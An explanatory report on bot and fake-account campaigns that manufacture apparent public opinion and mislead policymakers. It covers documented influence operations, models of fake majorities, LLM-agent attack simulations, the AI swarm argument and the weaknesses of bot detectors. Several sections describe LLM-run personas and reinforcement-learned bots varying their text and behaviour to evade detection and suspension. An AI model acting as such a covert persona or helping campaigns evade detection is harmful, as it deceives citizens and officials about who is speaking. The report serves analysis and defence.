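# Automated manipulation of public opinion on social media and its effect on policymakers

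## How manufactured opinion can reach a policymaker

Governments, companies, political parties and campaign groups use fake and automated social media accounts to push opinions, inflame conflicts between groups and make a position look more popular than it is. These posts may change voters' minds. They can also reach officials and their staff, who read social media partly to find out what voters want.

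In a hypothetical case, 300 accounts controlled by one operator post that a planned data centre will push up electricity bills in a county, then like and repost each other. The platform's ranking software treats the burst of activity as interest and shows the posts to more people. A local reporter looking for reactions quotes three of the posts in a story about angry residents. An aide to a state legislator includes the story in the morning press summary. The legislator concludes that voters back home are furious, which may be true, but nobody along the way has checked.

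Some evidence supports each step. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes the first step as the classic method, in which operators inflate how often a message appears and how many reactions it gets so that the ranking software makes it more visible. Some operators fake only the numbers. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators were using bots to inflate view counts on made-up posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates before the US midterm elections.

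Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison searched 33 major US news outlets for tweets from Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA), which ran fake American personas. *The Twitter Exploit* (2018) reported that 32 of the 33 had embedded at least one such tweet, in a total of 116 articles. In 64% of those articles, the tweets served as a source of opinion, because journalists treated talk on Twitter as evidence of what the public felt. A follow-up article, *The Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, also found that most of the embedded tweets appeared as the views of everyday users. However, 116 articles is a tiny share of what 33 outlets publish in almost three years.

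Walgrave and Soontjens (2023), in *How politicians learn about public opinion*, asked politicians in five countries to rank eight ways of finding out what the public wants. Direct contact with citizens came first, traditional news media second and social media fifth. A politician who discounts tweets may therefore still trust a newspaper article that quotes them. Letters and emails can reach officials directly. For *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues interviewed and surveyed US congressional staff and found that offices keep records of the correspondence they receive. Posts, trends, letters, consultation comments and polls are all opinion signals, meaning anything from which an official infers what the public wants. Neither study traces a fake post through to a decision.

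### Terms that are easy to confuse

An automated account, or bot, uses software to produce its posts or reactions, with or without human supervision. A fake account misstates who runs it, and many are run by people without automation. Many automated accounts, such as those that post earthquake alerts, are honest. On some accounts, a person picks the material and software posts it. When Twitter disclosed Russian activity around the 2016 US election, it listed 3,814 accounts linked to the IRA, which it seems to have regarded as more human-run, separately from 50,258 automated accounts linked to Russia. *QAnon Propaganda on Twitter as Information Warfare* (2022) repeats a warning from earlier research that studies looking only for automation miss campaigns that people run at least partly by hand.

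Even a president can mistake ordinary automated web traffic for propaganda bots. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, a large Russian technology company. A chart from Cloudflare, a firm that handles traffic for millions of websites, showed automated traffic from Yandex's network dropping almost to zero. A story spread that the strikes had knocked out Russia's propaganda bots, and President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine helped spread it. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, called this a large leap from what the chart showed. Facciani (2026), in *The Russian Bots Didn't Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?*, points out that the "bots" in the chart were mostly web crawlers, which are programs that visit pages to index them for search engines and don't post on social media.

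Fake accounts can also tell the truth. Only 5% of the IRA tweets that the Wisconsin researchers found in the news carried misinformation. Most expressed opinions, which are hard to fact-check even when the American expressing them is invented. Such accounts deceive readers about who is speaking and how many speakers there are. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, so applies the rules on its policy page *Inauthentic Behavior* regardless of the posts' content or ideology. As early as 2010, *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* described a detection system for Twitter that focused on how a message spread rather than on its content.

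Coordination can be honest. Petitions and trade union letter-writing drives are coordinated, but they don't mislead anyone as long as real people sign their own names. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means several accounts working together while misleading others about who they are or how they are connected. Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, makes a paid or centrally run campaign look like spontaneous public support. An influence operation is any organised attempt to shift opinion or policy while hiding who is behind it.

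Some campaigns fall between these. *Trend Alert* (2021) describes how organisers in India's 2019 general election directed supporters to post in concert to push topics up Twitter's trending list. At least some of those who joined in sincerely supported the cause, but their posting was not spontaneous, and a politician looking at the trending list could not have known this. People also converge on a hashtag without an organiser when a joke or an outrage catches on. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "coordinated behaviour" for suspiciously similar activity, whether or not the accounts are authentic. Its data from the 2019 UK election showed which accounts acted alike but could not show whether they were genuine.

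Meta uses the term "foreign interference" when the operators are in a different country from their audience, but much of this activity is domestic. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) covers operations in Cuba, Serbia and Bolivia that were linked to governments or ruling parties and aimed at their own countries' politics. Schroeder and colleagues count domestic political elites and parties among the major drivers of disinformation.

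Manipulation is harder to judge when foreign accounts push an opinion that local people already hold. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* that it had banned accounts, probably from China, which had generated comments blaming data centres for rising electricity prices. It named the campaign "Data Center Bandwagon" and described the debate as legitimate. In August X reported a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reported a Clemson University researcher's finding that most of the accounts X blamed for the backlash against data centres had no engagement. An official who took the discovery of these accounts as proof that the backlash was Chinese would dismiss real constituents,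 and so misread the public as much as an official who was fooled by the bots.

### Three effects

Automated manipulation can change what people think about an issue, stir up hostility or action, or change what officials believe people think. Writers on the subject often don't distinguish these effects, but each can happen without the others.

People who already loathe the other party can come to loathe it more without changing their views on tax or immigration. Political scientists call dislike and distrust of people on the other side affective polarisation, and distinguish it from disagreement on issues. People also don't have to change their views to attend a rally advertised by a fake account.

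Misleading an official can take less work than persuading voters. Suppose a legislator's office gets 40 messages about a bill in a week, 20 for and 20 against. An operator sends 60 more against it, under invented names. If the aide counting them doesn't check addresses, the tally becomes 80 against and 20 for, even though no voter has changed their mind or seen the messages. To persuade the district, the operator would have to reach many thousands of people and convince them.

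Experimenters can measure how astroturfing comments affect readers' perception of public opinion separately from how they affect readers' own opinions. The University of Passau's *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions* summarises work in which a few such comments shifted readers' perception of public opinion in the intended direction. Another experiment, reported in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle, 2021), examined the effect of pro-Russian comments on 2,353 people's own opinions and on how certain they were of them. Neither experiment was about officials, who have staff and other sources to consult.

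The effects can also reinforce each other. Schroeder and colleagues expect synthetic consensus, the appearance of wide agreement created by accounts under common control, to sway citizens too, since people adjust their views to what their peers seem to think.

### Who runs these campaigns

States run influence operations both abroad and at home. Abroad, the aim is usually to hurt a rival or win support for a policy. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation in Latin America whose main purpose was to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The operators set up a fake research centre and recruited local people, who apparently did their research in good faith without knowing whom they were working for. At home, a government may care more about looking popular and keeping opponents off the streets. *How Pro-Regime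 Bots are Used in Russia to Demobilize Opposition*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reports that between 2015 and 2018, pro-government Twitter bots in Russia tweeted more when large street protests took place.

States often hire contractors to run these campaigns. In 2024 the New York Times reported, in an article carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had allocated about $2 million to a covert campaign and hired Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, to run it. Hundreds of fake accounts posed as Americans and posted pro-Israel comments, with a focus on US lawmakers. This route to policymakers is much shorter than the one through a reporter and a press summary. The ministry denied involvement, according to Ynetnews' *Israel runs covert influence campaign targeting US lawmakers, report*. DFRLab's *Online tool helps social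 media accounts amplify pro-Israel messages* (2024) recounts that Meta banned hundreds of the accounts and sent Stoic a cease-and-desist order. In such an arrangement, a contractor that wants its fee has a reason to report big numbers to a client seeking political support, whether or not anybody read the posts.

Political parties want to look like winners and to make their opponents look isolated. Companies want a rule, a permit or a sale. In the 2017 fight over net neutrality (the US rule that internet providers treat all traffic alike), broadband industry money paid for millions of comments in the names of people who had not written them. Other people run fake accounts to earn money from engagement, and may not care which side they inflame. Gleicher (2020), then Facebook's head of security policy, distinguished in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* between operations that hide their source to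 manipulate public debate and behaviour that is mainly about amplification. The two can look alike from outside. DiResta (2026), who spent years analysing such networks at Stanford, explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that even a platform that can see login patterns and device data may be confident that a network operates from China without knowing who runs it or whether the government gave the orders.

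### From hired commenters to AI personas

The early campaigns relied on people. In 2009 an Israeli foreign ministry official described a team the ministry was hiring to rally support after that year's war in Gaza, according to Michigan Public (2024). *Keeping it Authentic* (2024) cites the South Korean intelligence service's coordinated Twitter campaign during the 2012 presidential election. Paid commenters cost less than rallies, but somebody still had to write every comment. With scripted bots, which were around in the same years, one operator could produce thousands of likes and reposts, though detectors caught the copies because they resembled each other. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems trained on text that can write and converse, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, made it easy to vary the messages. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) warned that an operator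 could now make messages seem to come from a wide range of individuals, and by 2024 Stoic was using OpenAI's tools to invent personas. AI swarms, in which many AI-run personas keep identities and memory, pursue one goal and adapt to responses, would also need less supervision. The older methods are still in use, as the Latin American researchers on a Russian payroll show.

### What kinds of evidence exist

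Researchers can use models and simulations to calculate how few accounts it takes to make a minority look like a majority, but the results depend on the modeller's assumptions, and real platforms may not behave as assumed. Counts of automated and fake accounts help estimate how much manipulation occurs, but their accuracy depends on the detectors used.

Case reports from platforms and investigators show who did what and how, but they provide much weaker evidence of results. DiResta's rule is that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. In one of her examples, six Chinese and Iranian networks targeted the 2022 US midterms, and 84% of their 705,864 tweets got no likes.

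To learn whether posts change beliefs or feed hostility, researchers compare people who saw them with people who didn't, or show them to volunteers in an experiment. It is hard to isolate cause in comparisons based on real campaigns. Experiments can isolate it, but in a less realistic setting. Researchers also study whether online manipulation brought people onto the streets in protests and violence, which is hard to determine because genuine grievances are nearly always present too.

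Surveys of officeholders show which signals they think they trust, and field experiments, in which researchers write to real offices, test how they respond to those signals. Consultation files and legal investigations can reveal forged opinion in an actual decision, though a file full of forged comments doesn't prove that they influenced anyone. Tests of countermeasures measure how many fakes a defence catches and how many real citizens it mistakes for fakes.

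## Models and simulations of fake majorities

The number of fake messages needed to reverse a legislator's mail count depends on how many genuine messages arrive and how they are split. If a legislator receives G genuine messages about a bill and a share s of them, more than half, support it, then supporters outnumber opponents by sG − (1 − s)G = G(2s − 1). An operator can reverse the count by sending more than that many fake messages against the bill. With 70 genuine messages and 60% support, the count is 42 for and 28 against, and 15 fakes make it 42 for and 43 against.

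The operator only has to overcome the lead, so faking a majority takes the fewest messages when opinion is closely divided and few people write. Had 90% of the 70 writers supported the bill, the operator would have needed 57 fakes. At 60% support and 7,000 genuine messages, the operator needs 1,401, which would take a person a long time to type but is easy for a script. Faking a majority is worthwhile even when an office gets little mail, because congressional staff report that an office may take notice of quite few comments. The arithmetic assumes that the aide gives every message the same weight and catches no fakes. If the aide catches four fakes in five, the operator has to send 75 instead of 15. That takes little extra effort, though a sudden flood of messages may look suspicious.

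People have good reason to be impressed by a large number of opinions, because many independent judgments carry more information than a few. But if every pair of n opinions has correlation r, together they carry only as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Independent errors tend to cancel, so the variance of the average is 1/n of the variance of a single opinion. If the errors are positively correlated, they cancel less, and the variance of the average rises to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of a single opinion's.

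When the correlation between accounts, r, is 0.1, 1,000 accounts provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. The margin of error of a poll would grow from about 3 percentage points to about 31. Even a million accounts would count as only about 10, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. If one operator dictates every post, r is 1 and all the accounts together count as one opinion.

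Genuine opinions correlate as well, since neighbours read the same newspaper and union members get the same email. But an office that receives 500 copies of one letter can see the template and discount the letters, while well-made personas hide the connection between their messages. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the "wisdom of crowds" depends on independent judgments, and that citizens who mistake AI personas for independent people will give their agreement too much weight. The formula also understates the damage because it covers only lost precision, and not the fact that fake accounts push the average in a direction the operator chose.

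### Majority illusions in networks

People on social media judge public opinion from the accounts they happen to see. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015), in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, showed that a rare opinion can look like the majority view to most people in a network without anyone faking anything. In their example network of 14 people, three hold some opinion. With one choice of those three, each of the other 11 sees the opinion among at least half of their contacts, but with a different choice, none of the other 11 do.

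A minority opinion can look like a majority one because popular people appear on many contact lists. In a network where 5% of people have 100 connections each and the other 95% have five, the average is 9.75 connections per person, and the popular 5% account for 5 of those 9.75, or 51%. If the connections are random and that 5% all hold an opinion nobody else shares, about half of the other users will see it among most of their contacts.

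Lerman and colleagues simulated networks of 10,000 nodes with a few hubs and many poorly connected members. In the most unequal networks, an opinion held by 5% of nodes could be the majority view among the neighbours of 60% to 80% of all nodes. This illusion of a majority grew when the holders were better connected, when hubs linked mostly to ordinary members instead of to each other, and when connections were spread more unequally. It also appeared in real networks. Among political blogs, an opinion held by 20% could look like the majority view to 60% or 70%. The researchers assigned the opinions themselves and moved them towards the hubs, so the blog figure shows what the pattern of links allows, not what bloggers believed.

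Small networks can produce the illusion too. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) uses a well-known map of friendships in a karate club with 34 members. If a particular eight of them hold an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 see it among at least half of their friends. *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (2026) proves that as a network with completely random links grows, the chance that most members are under the illusion shrinks to zero. In a model with features common in real networks, that chance approaches 100% under some settings.

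A few widely followed accounts are therefore more useful to an operator than thousands of new ones that nobody follows. A new bot can still have an effect if its likes cause the ranking software to show a post widely, or if somebody well connected reposts something it wrote.

Concluding that the illusion changes anyone's mind requires a separate assumption. In the threshold model, which researchers often use for the spread of behaviour, a person adopts an opinion once a set share of their contacts hold it. With the threshold at half, the three people who hold the opinion in the first arrangement of the 14-person network eventually convert everybody, but in the second arrangement the opinion doesn't spread. Real people may be harder to persuade, and they can also learn about public opinion from polls and newspapers.

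### Information gerrymandering

*Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019) tested a related idea with 2,520 people recruited online. Each game had 24 places, split into two parties of 12, and lasted four minutes. Players could keep changing their voting intention while watching a poll of a few other players. A player earned 2 units if their own party ended with more than 60% of the vote, 0.5 if the other party did, and nothing if neither did. Players therefore had a reason to vote for the other party when their own looked beaten.

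In electoral gerrymandering, a party draws district lines so that its opponents waste votes. In this game, polls take the place of districts. Every player appears in the same number of polls, so nobody has more influence than anybody else. But a party gains if its members appear in opponents' polls just often enough to tip them, while the other party's members appear mostly in the polls of people who already agree with them. A player whose poll is two-thirds their own party scores +2/3, and one whose poll is two-thirds opponents scores −2/3. The difference between the two parties' average scores, called the influence gap, predicts which party benefits.

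With balanced polls, each party won about a quarter of the games and the rest ended in deadlock. With gerrymandered polls, the favoured party took 57% of the vote on average, and as much as 67%, and it won significantly more often than its opponent. According to MIT News' *How “information gerrymandering” influences voters*, about half of the players switched sides when their poll showed the other party heading for victory, and almost nobody switched otherwise.

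The researchers then replaced players with bots that always voted for their own party. Six well-placed bots, a quarter of the players, gave their side 53% of the vote on average. That side also won more games, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The bots had a much larger effect on deadlock. Only 18% of these games reached a decision, compared with 55% under balanced polls. When both parties had bots, no game reached a decision. This matters for legislatures because an operator who wants to stop a bill doesn't need a majority against it.

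Players in this experiment gave in because of what they thought others would do and because they were rewarded for it, not because the bots persuaded them. Ordinary voters get no bonus for joining the winning side. Legislators may be more like the players, since many of them prefer a compromise to no bill at all. Stewart and colleagues found lopsided patterns of influence in records of who co-sponsored bills with whom, in the US Congress and in six of eight European legislative chambers, but such records can't show that the pattern changed any votes.

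The influence of a small, committed group also depends on the voting rule. *Vulnerability of democratic electoral systems* (2023) simulates voters who influence one another, along with a few "zealots" (who could be agitators or bots) who never change their minds. Zealots making up about 1% of the population won their party almost every seat under plurality voting, but nearly 4% still fell short of a complete victory under proportional representation. The 1% figure is probably so low largely because the simulated voters have no ordinary policy views or party loyalties.

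### The argument about AI swarms

All of these models start with the fake accounts already in place. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI will make such accounts far more numerous and harder to recognise. They start from Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper partly attributes these results to the use of human labour, which is expensive and slow to adapt, but notes that the operation also aimed to spread distrust.

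The paper then argues that LLMs remove those limits, a claim supported by experiments. LLMs can write propaganda cheaply without making it less credible. People have rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by humans, and conversations with an LLM have shifted deep-seated beliefs in the laboratory. These findings are good evidence about text and one-to-one conversation, but provide little evidence about social media feeds, where users haven't agreed to have a conversation.

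With a swarm, one operator could run thousands of personas that coordinate as events unfold. The personas could map a social network and work their way into its communities. They could vary their language, pictures and posting times enough to escape detectors that look for suspicious similarity. They could also test messages on a huge scale, keep the ones that work, and stay active for years. Researchers have demonstrated many of the parts, such as agents with memory and groups of agents that develop shared conventions. But the paper cites no case of a complete swarm at work in politics, and it mostly presents these capabilities as possibilities.

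From these capabilities the paper derives a series of harms:

- Personas planted in many communities create a synthetic consensus, and citizens adjust to it.
- The loss of independent voices makes crowds less wise.
- Different communities get different tailored falsehoods, which makes agreement between them harder.
- Fabricated text ends up in the training data of future AI models.
- Waves of personalised abuse drive politicians, journalists and researchers out of public life.
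- People stop trusting what they read and withdraw, while attention shifts to celebrities and other established names.
- Swarms stir people into action or discourage them from voting, and erode trust in courts and election authorities until emergency measures seem acceptable.

The claim about training data has the most specific evidence from the field, though it shows only an attempt. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of sites that few humans visit, which suggests that its operators are writing for the crawlers that feed AI models. The other claims rest on general findings about social influence and on expected capabilities, and the paper calls them "conditional claims that may materialize". An earlier preprint by Schroeder and colleagues made stronger claims, describing "profound threats to democracy" and an illusion of majority agreement "within days",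 a phrase missing from the version in *Science*. It also acknowledged that field experiments find modest attitude shifts, if any.

The weakest step is probably the one from producing posts cheaply to influencing people. AI solves the problem if the Russian posts failed because writers were expensive, but if hardly anyone outside a small, committed group was paying attention, a thousand times as many posts may fail too. Better targeting could get more people to pay attention, but nobody has shown how many more. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risks for Africa, still leaves to future research the question of when coordinated fake participation becomes influential.

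The paper discusses officials mainly as targets of abuse or possible operators, and hardly at all as readers whom a swarm might mislead. Yet the tally at the start of this section requires none of the advanced capabilities. The paper's policy proposals, which range from swarm detectors to an international observatory, also focus on platforms and AI companies.

### Simulated attacks on simulated people

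Several teams have tested parts of this argument using LLM agents, in this case copies of a language model that each play one social media user. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 users based on the posting histories of real people on the discussion site Reddit. They added 80 attackers, 29% of the total, who argued against the initial majority for 50 rounds. They then measured the share of the 200 whose posts took the attackers' side and compared it with a run without attackers.

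That share rose from 2% to 35.2% on capitalism, from 8% to 29.5% on Brexit and from 7.5% to 20% on abortion. On feminism it rose from zero to 0.5%, the equivalent of one user. He and colleagues explain the differences by the strength of the existing consensus, which they call weak for capitalism and strong for feminism. Their figures fit this explanation poorly, because without attackers 89.4% ended up in favour of capitalism and only 79.5% in favour of feminism.

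The abortion simulations also included attacks of different sizes. Five or 20 attackers had no detectable effect, but 40 did. Withdrawing all 80 attackers after ten rounds left a shift of about one point at the end, compared with 5.5 points when they were withdrawn after 30. Visibility seems to have mattered more than the number of attackers, since in a smaller group of 50 users, a single attacker whose posts everyone saw raised the opposing share from 10.4% to 42.9%.

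In most simulations, and in real campaigns, more accounts also means more posts, so it is hard to tell whether people respond to the number of accounts or the number of posts. Usman and Williamson (2026) designed the trials in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* to separate the two. Each trial had 12 ordinary agents and either one attacker or four attackers taking turns, so attackers made up 8% or 25% of the accounts. In both cases, every ordinary agent saw five posts per round, exactly one of them hostile. The outcome measure was how far the ordinary agents moved towards the attackers' position on a scale from −3 to +3.

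Four sources were not reliably more persuasive to LLM agents than one. The difference was +0.057 with four small language models and −0.040 with three larger ones, and either could be due to chance. The analysis was fixed before the results were seen, which makes this null finding more credible than most. It counts against the idea that agreement among several sources is persuasive in itself, at least when the audience consists of LLMs. However, four is a small number of sources, and none of the agents saw several attackers agreeing in one feed.

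*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) put 1,000 attackers among 10,000 simulated civilians, so attackers made up 9% of the total. It compared 13 such runs with 13 matched runs without attackers. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by 0.13 more than in the matched runs. In a separate set of runs, trust in public institutions fell by 0.34 more. About half of the civilians had some recorded contact with an attacker. The research team includes Schroeder and two of his co-authors on the swarm paper.

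These shifts are small, but their size doesn't mean much because it depends on a rate the researchers chose for each topic. After each recorded exposure, an LLM judges how persuasive the post is, and a formula multiplies that score by the civilian's trust in the source, a discount for repetition, the topic's rate and a few other factors. Doubling the rate would roughly double the shift. Olejnik and colleagues say they are not estimating real-world persuasion. They offer the system as a way to trace how a campaign's post leads to an exposure and then to a change in the civilian's score.

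Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, simulated division instead of persuasion. They turned two to six accounts in a network into very active extremists. Opinions spread further apart, especially when the extremists were in different communities and never changed their minds. The study measures polarisation as the variance of opinions on an issue, which doesn't capture affective polarisation. That variance includes the extremists' own opinions, which account for some of the increase.

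### What simulated people cannot show

*LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Chuang and colleagues that LLM agents drift towards accurate information, and so towards agreement, whatever persona they play. In a simulated attack, this could make the agents too resistant to falsehoods, but it could also make them too willing to accept any argument that sounds reasonable. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) warns that simulated people vary less within social groups than real people do and may respond differently to social pressure. Studies of fake majorities need to model that response accurately.

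*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) argues that believable dialogue does not prove that a model makes decisions the way humans do. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) asks whether agents' convergence on a norm reflects social dynamics or patterns in the training data. Language models are trained on many descriptions of bandwagons, so simulated agents may join a majority because the model is reproducing a familiar pattern.

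Results can also change with the model and with how the outcome is measured. In an exploratory stage of their project, Usman and Williamson had two LLMs judge agents' stances after exposure to misinformation. The judges agreed on only 43.6% of the labels and disagreed about the direction of the treatments' effects, so the researchers dropped the comparison. Using only one judge would have hidden this disagreement. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for checking how robust simulation results are before basing scientific claims on them.

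A more basic difference is that simulated users read whatever the software shows them. They don't scroll past, mute an account, close the app or ask a friend whether the story is true. Real campaigns often fail to get people's attention, as with the networks whose tweets mostly got no likes. None of these four simulations includes a legislator or an aide, so they can't test whether fake posts mislead officials. Experiments that put human participants in front of groups of AI agents avoid some of these problems, because the people being persuaded are real.

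## Counting automated and fake accounts

The researchers had to choose what share of the simulated accounts would be attackers, and in the main attacks they used between 8% and 29%. Outsiders can't look up the real share on X or Facebook. Estimates differ widely, partly because detectors make mistakes and partly because some people count accounts while others count posts or views.

The claim that drone strikes had silenced Russia's bots rested on a chart of web traffic, which had no data on drone strikes, Russia or bots. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, checked activity on social media. Its report *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined viral claims about supporters of Germany's AfD, Reform UK and Donald Trump's MAGA movement, and found no notable decline in activity.

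### Scoring one account at a time

Academic researchers have mostly counted bots with classifiers, programs that score each account by how closely it resembles known bots. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) lists the clues that early detectors relied on, including very frequent posting, repetitive text, new accounts that follow many people but have few followers, and tight clusters of accounts that follow each other.

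Even an accurate classifier can produce a badly wrong count when bots are rare. Suppose 5% of 100,000 accounts are bots, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both bots and people. It catches 4,750 of the 5,000 bots, but it also flags 5% of the 95,000 people, which is another 4,750 accounts. Half of the flagged accounts are human, and counting them all as bots gives a bot share of 9.5%, nearly double the true figure. If only 1% of the accounts were bots, 84% of those flagged would be human.

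A researcher who knows the detector's error rates can correct the total. If the detector flags a share f of all accounts, catches a share c of the bots and wrongly flags a share w of the people, the true share of bots is (f − w)/(c − w). Here that gives (0.095 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or 5%. The researcher still can't tell which of the 9,500 flagged accounts are human. The corrected share also depends heavily on w. If the detector wrongly flagged 9.5% of people instead of 5%, it would flag the same 9.5% of accounts on a platform with no bots.

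Botometer, long the most popular of these tools for Twitter, did worse than that on several groups of real people. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) reports that, at the usual cut-off, the midpoint of its scale, Botometer labelled 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. The paper also reports that Botometer misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. Botometer missed 36% of the bots in one verified collection and 60.7% in another.

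If the detector in the example above had the error rate for Nobel laureates and the lower of the two miss rates, it would flag 3,200 bots and 11,400 people, so 78% of the flagged accounts would be human. Nobel laureates aren't typical Twitter users, though, and correcting a count requires the error rate for typical users, which these samples don't provide.

*Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) recounts similar criticism by Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, who warned that even cautious cut-offs can mislabel many people as bots and many bots as people. It also reports that Botometer's makers kept updating the tool and advised in their FAQ against using a fixed score to divide accounts into bots and humans. This is a fair defence of the tool, but not of the studies that used a cut-off anyway. The 2022 critique also concluded that the then-current version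 still flagged far too many people as bots.

Moving the cut-off can reverse a finding. In *Echoes of Automation*, Bal and Pacheco (2025) studied more than 315 million tweets about Brazilian politics from 2018 to 2022, using scores from BotometerLite, a related tool. The supposed bots were emotionally flatter than the humans at cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7, but had sharper emotional spikes than the humans at 0.9. Replies also rose from about 25% to nearly 80% of the tweets from accounts above the 0.9 cut-off after the 2018 election, which Bal and Pacheco take as a sign that bots were infiltrating conversations. But fewer accounts pass a stricter cut-off, and averages over fewer accounts vary more, so some of the spikes may be noise.

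These results describe Twitter before LLMs were widely available. Detectors have used repetitive text as one sign of automation, and LLMs make that sign less reliable. Ferrara expected detectors that depend on language to struggle, and recommended combining text with behaviour and network data.

Bots can also learn to disguise their behaviour. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 recruited people and 80 bots. The bots were divided equally among four campaigns, which promoted positions such as a 2% wealth tax. The software running the bots had learned by trial and error in a simulated network. It was rewarded when bots gained human followers or shifted the sentiment of accounts around them, and penalised when a detector suspended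 bots. Each campaign started with five active bots and kept 15 in reserve to replace suspended ones.

Only 86 of the 225 people took an active part, and they were poor at spotting the bots. La Gatta and colleagues use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported accounts that are bots with the share of all bots that people report. Men scored 0.45 and women 0.44, while someone who reported every account on the platform would have scored about 0.42. Native English speakers did much better than others (0.52 against 0.15), and people aged 35 or over did better than younger ones (0.57 against 0.34), though these groups were small. Combining people's reports with AI predictions worked better than either alone.

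La Gatta and colleagues also cite comparisons in which detectors classified the same accounts differently, so two careful teams can get different totals from the same data.

Timing can expose fake accounts even when their writing is fluent. The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet, described a US network in which about 80% of the accounts dated from September and October 2024. A quarter of the posts appeared at more than 200 words per minute, faster than any person types. That speed rules out typing on the spot, but a person may still have chosen the posts and pasted them in. *Digital Yard Signs*, a report from Clemson University, describes a different sign in a network on X, whose accounts only replied to other people's posts and never responded when somebody answered them.

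### Looking for improbable similarity

Accounts that look normal individually may look suspicious when compared. If two accounts each repost ten posts and eight of them are the same, their cosine similarity is 8/√(10 × 10), or 0.8, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means complete overlap. Two accounts that each picked ten posts at random from 10,000 would have 0.01 posts in common on average. But people don't pick at random, so two sincere fans of the same politician may have eight out of ten posts in common without knowing of each other.

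The UK election data that Di Marco and colleagues used came from a procedure of this kind. Researchers selected the most influential users, calculated the similarity of each pair, linked similar users into a network, removed the weaker links and looked for clusters. A later study kept the users connected by the top 1% of similarity scores. This rule will flag accounts as "coordinated" in any dataset, even one where nobody coordinated, because every ranking has a top 1%. It is a reasonable way to find suspects, but it can't be used to estimate how many accounts are coordinated.

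Researchers can judge such methods better using accounts that a platform has already tied to an influence operation. Di Marco and colleagues also used a dataset that combines such accounts with a control group of ordinary users who posted on the same topics at the same time. In the networks they built from it, the share of operation accounts ranged from 7 of 10,141 in one Russian campaign to 140 of 275 in a campaign from Spain.

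They then simulated how far posts from the operation accounts would spread. In some campaigns, the posts spread at least as far as those from an equal number of the best-connected accounts, while in others they had little reach. In the UK data, where they could examine 49,331 reconstructed retweet chains, coordinated accounts had limited influence. The simulation gives every link the same chance of passing a post on, so it measures how well placed the accounts were in the network, not how interesting people found their posts.

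LLM text evades detectors that search for copied wording, but it does less to hide accounts that repost the same things or post at the same times. Di Marco and colleagues cite evidence that LLM agents acting without human control show coordination patterns similar to those in real campaigns. An operator could tell its personas to act less alike, as predicted in the paper on AI swarms, but accounts that rarely boost the same post can't make it look very popular.

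### What platforms remove

Platforms can see login and device data that outside researchers can't, but their removal figures count the accounts removed over a period, not the fakes present at any one time. Suppose a platform always has a million live fake accounts because spammers replace each one as soon as it is removed. If the accounts last ten days on average, the platform removes 36.5 million a year. If it starts removing them after one day, the annual total rises to 365 million, although users still encounter a million fakes. A record number of removals can therefore mean better enforcement, more attempts to create fake accounts, or both.

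The published figures are also patchy. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) found that X's latest report covered 2024 and that Meta gave figures for Facebook but not Instagram. YouTube and Bluesky published only partial annual numbers. TikTok gave the most detail and was the only company to answer the researchers' questions.

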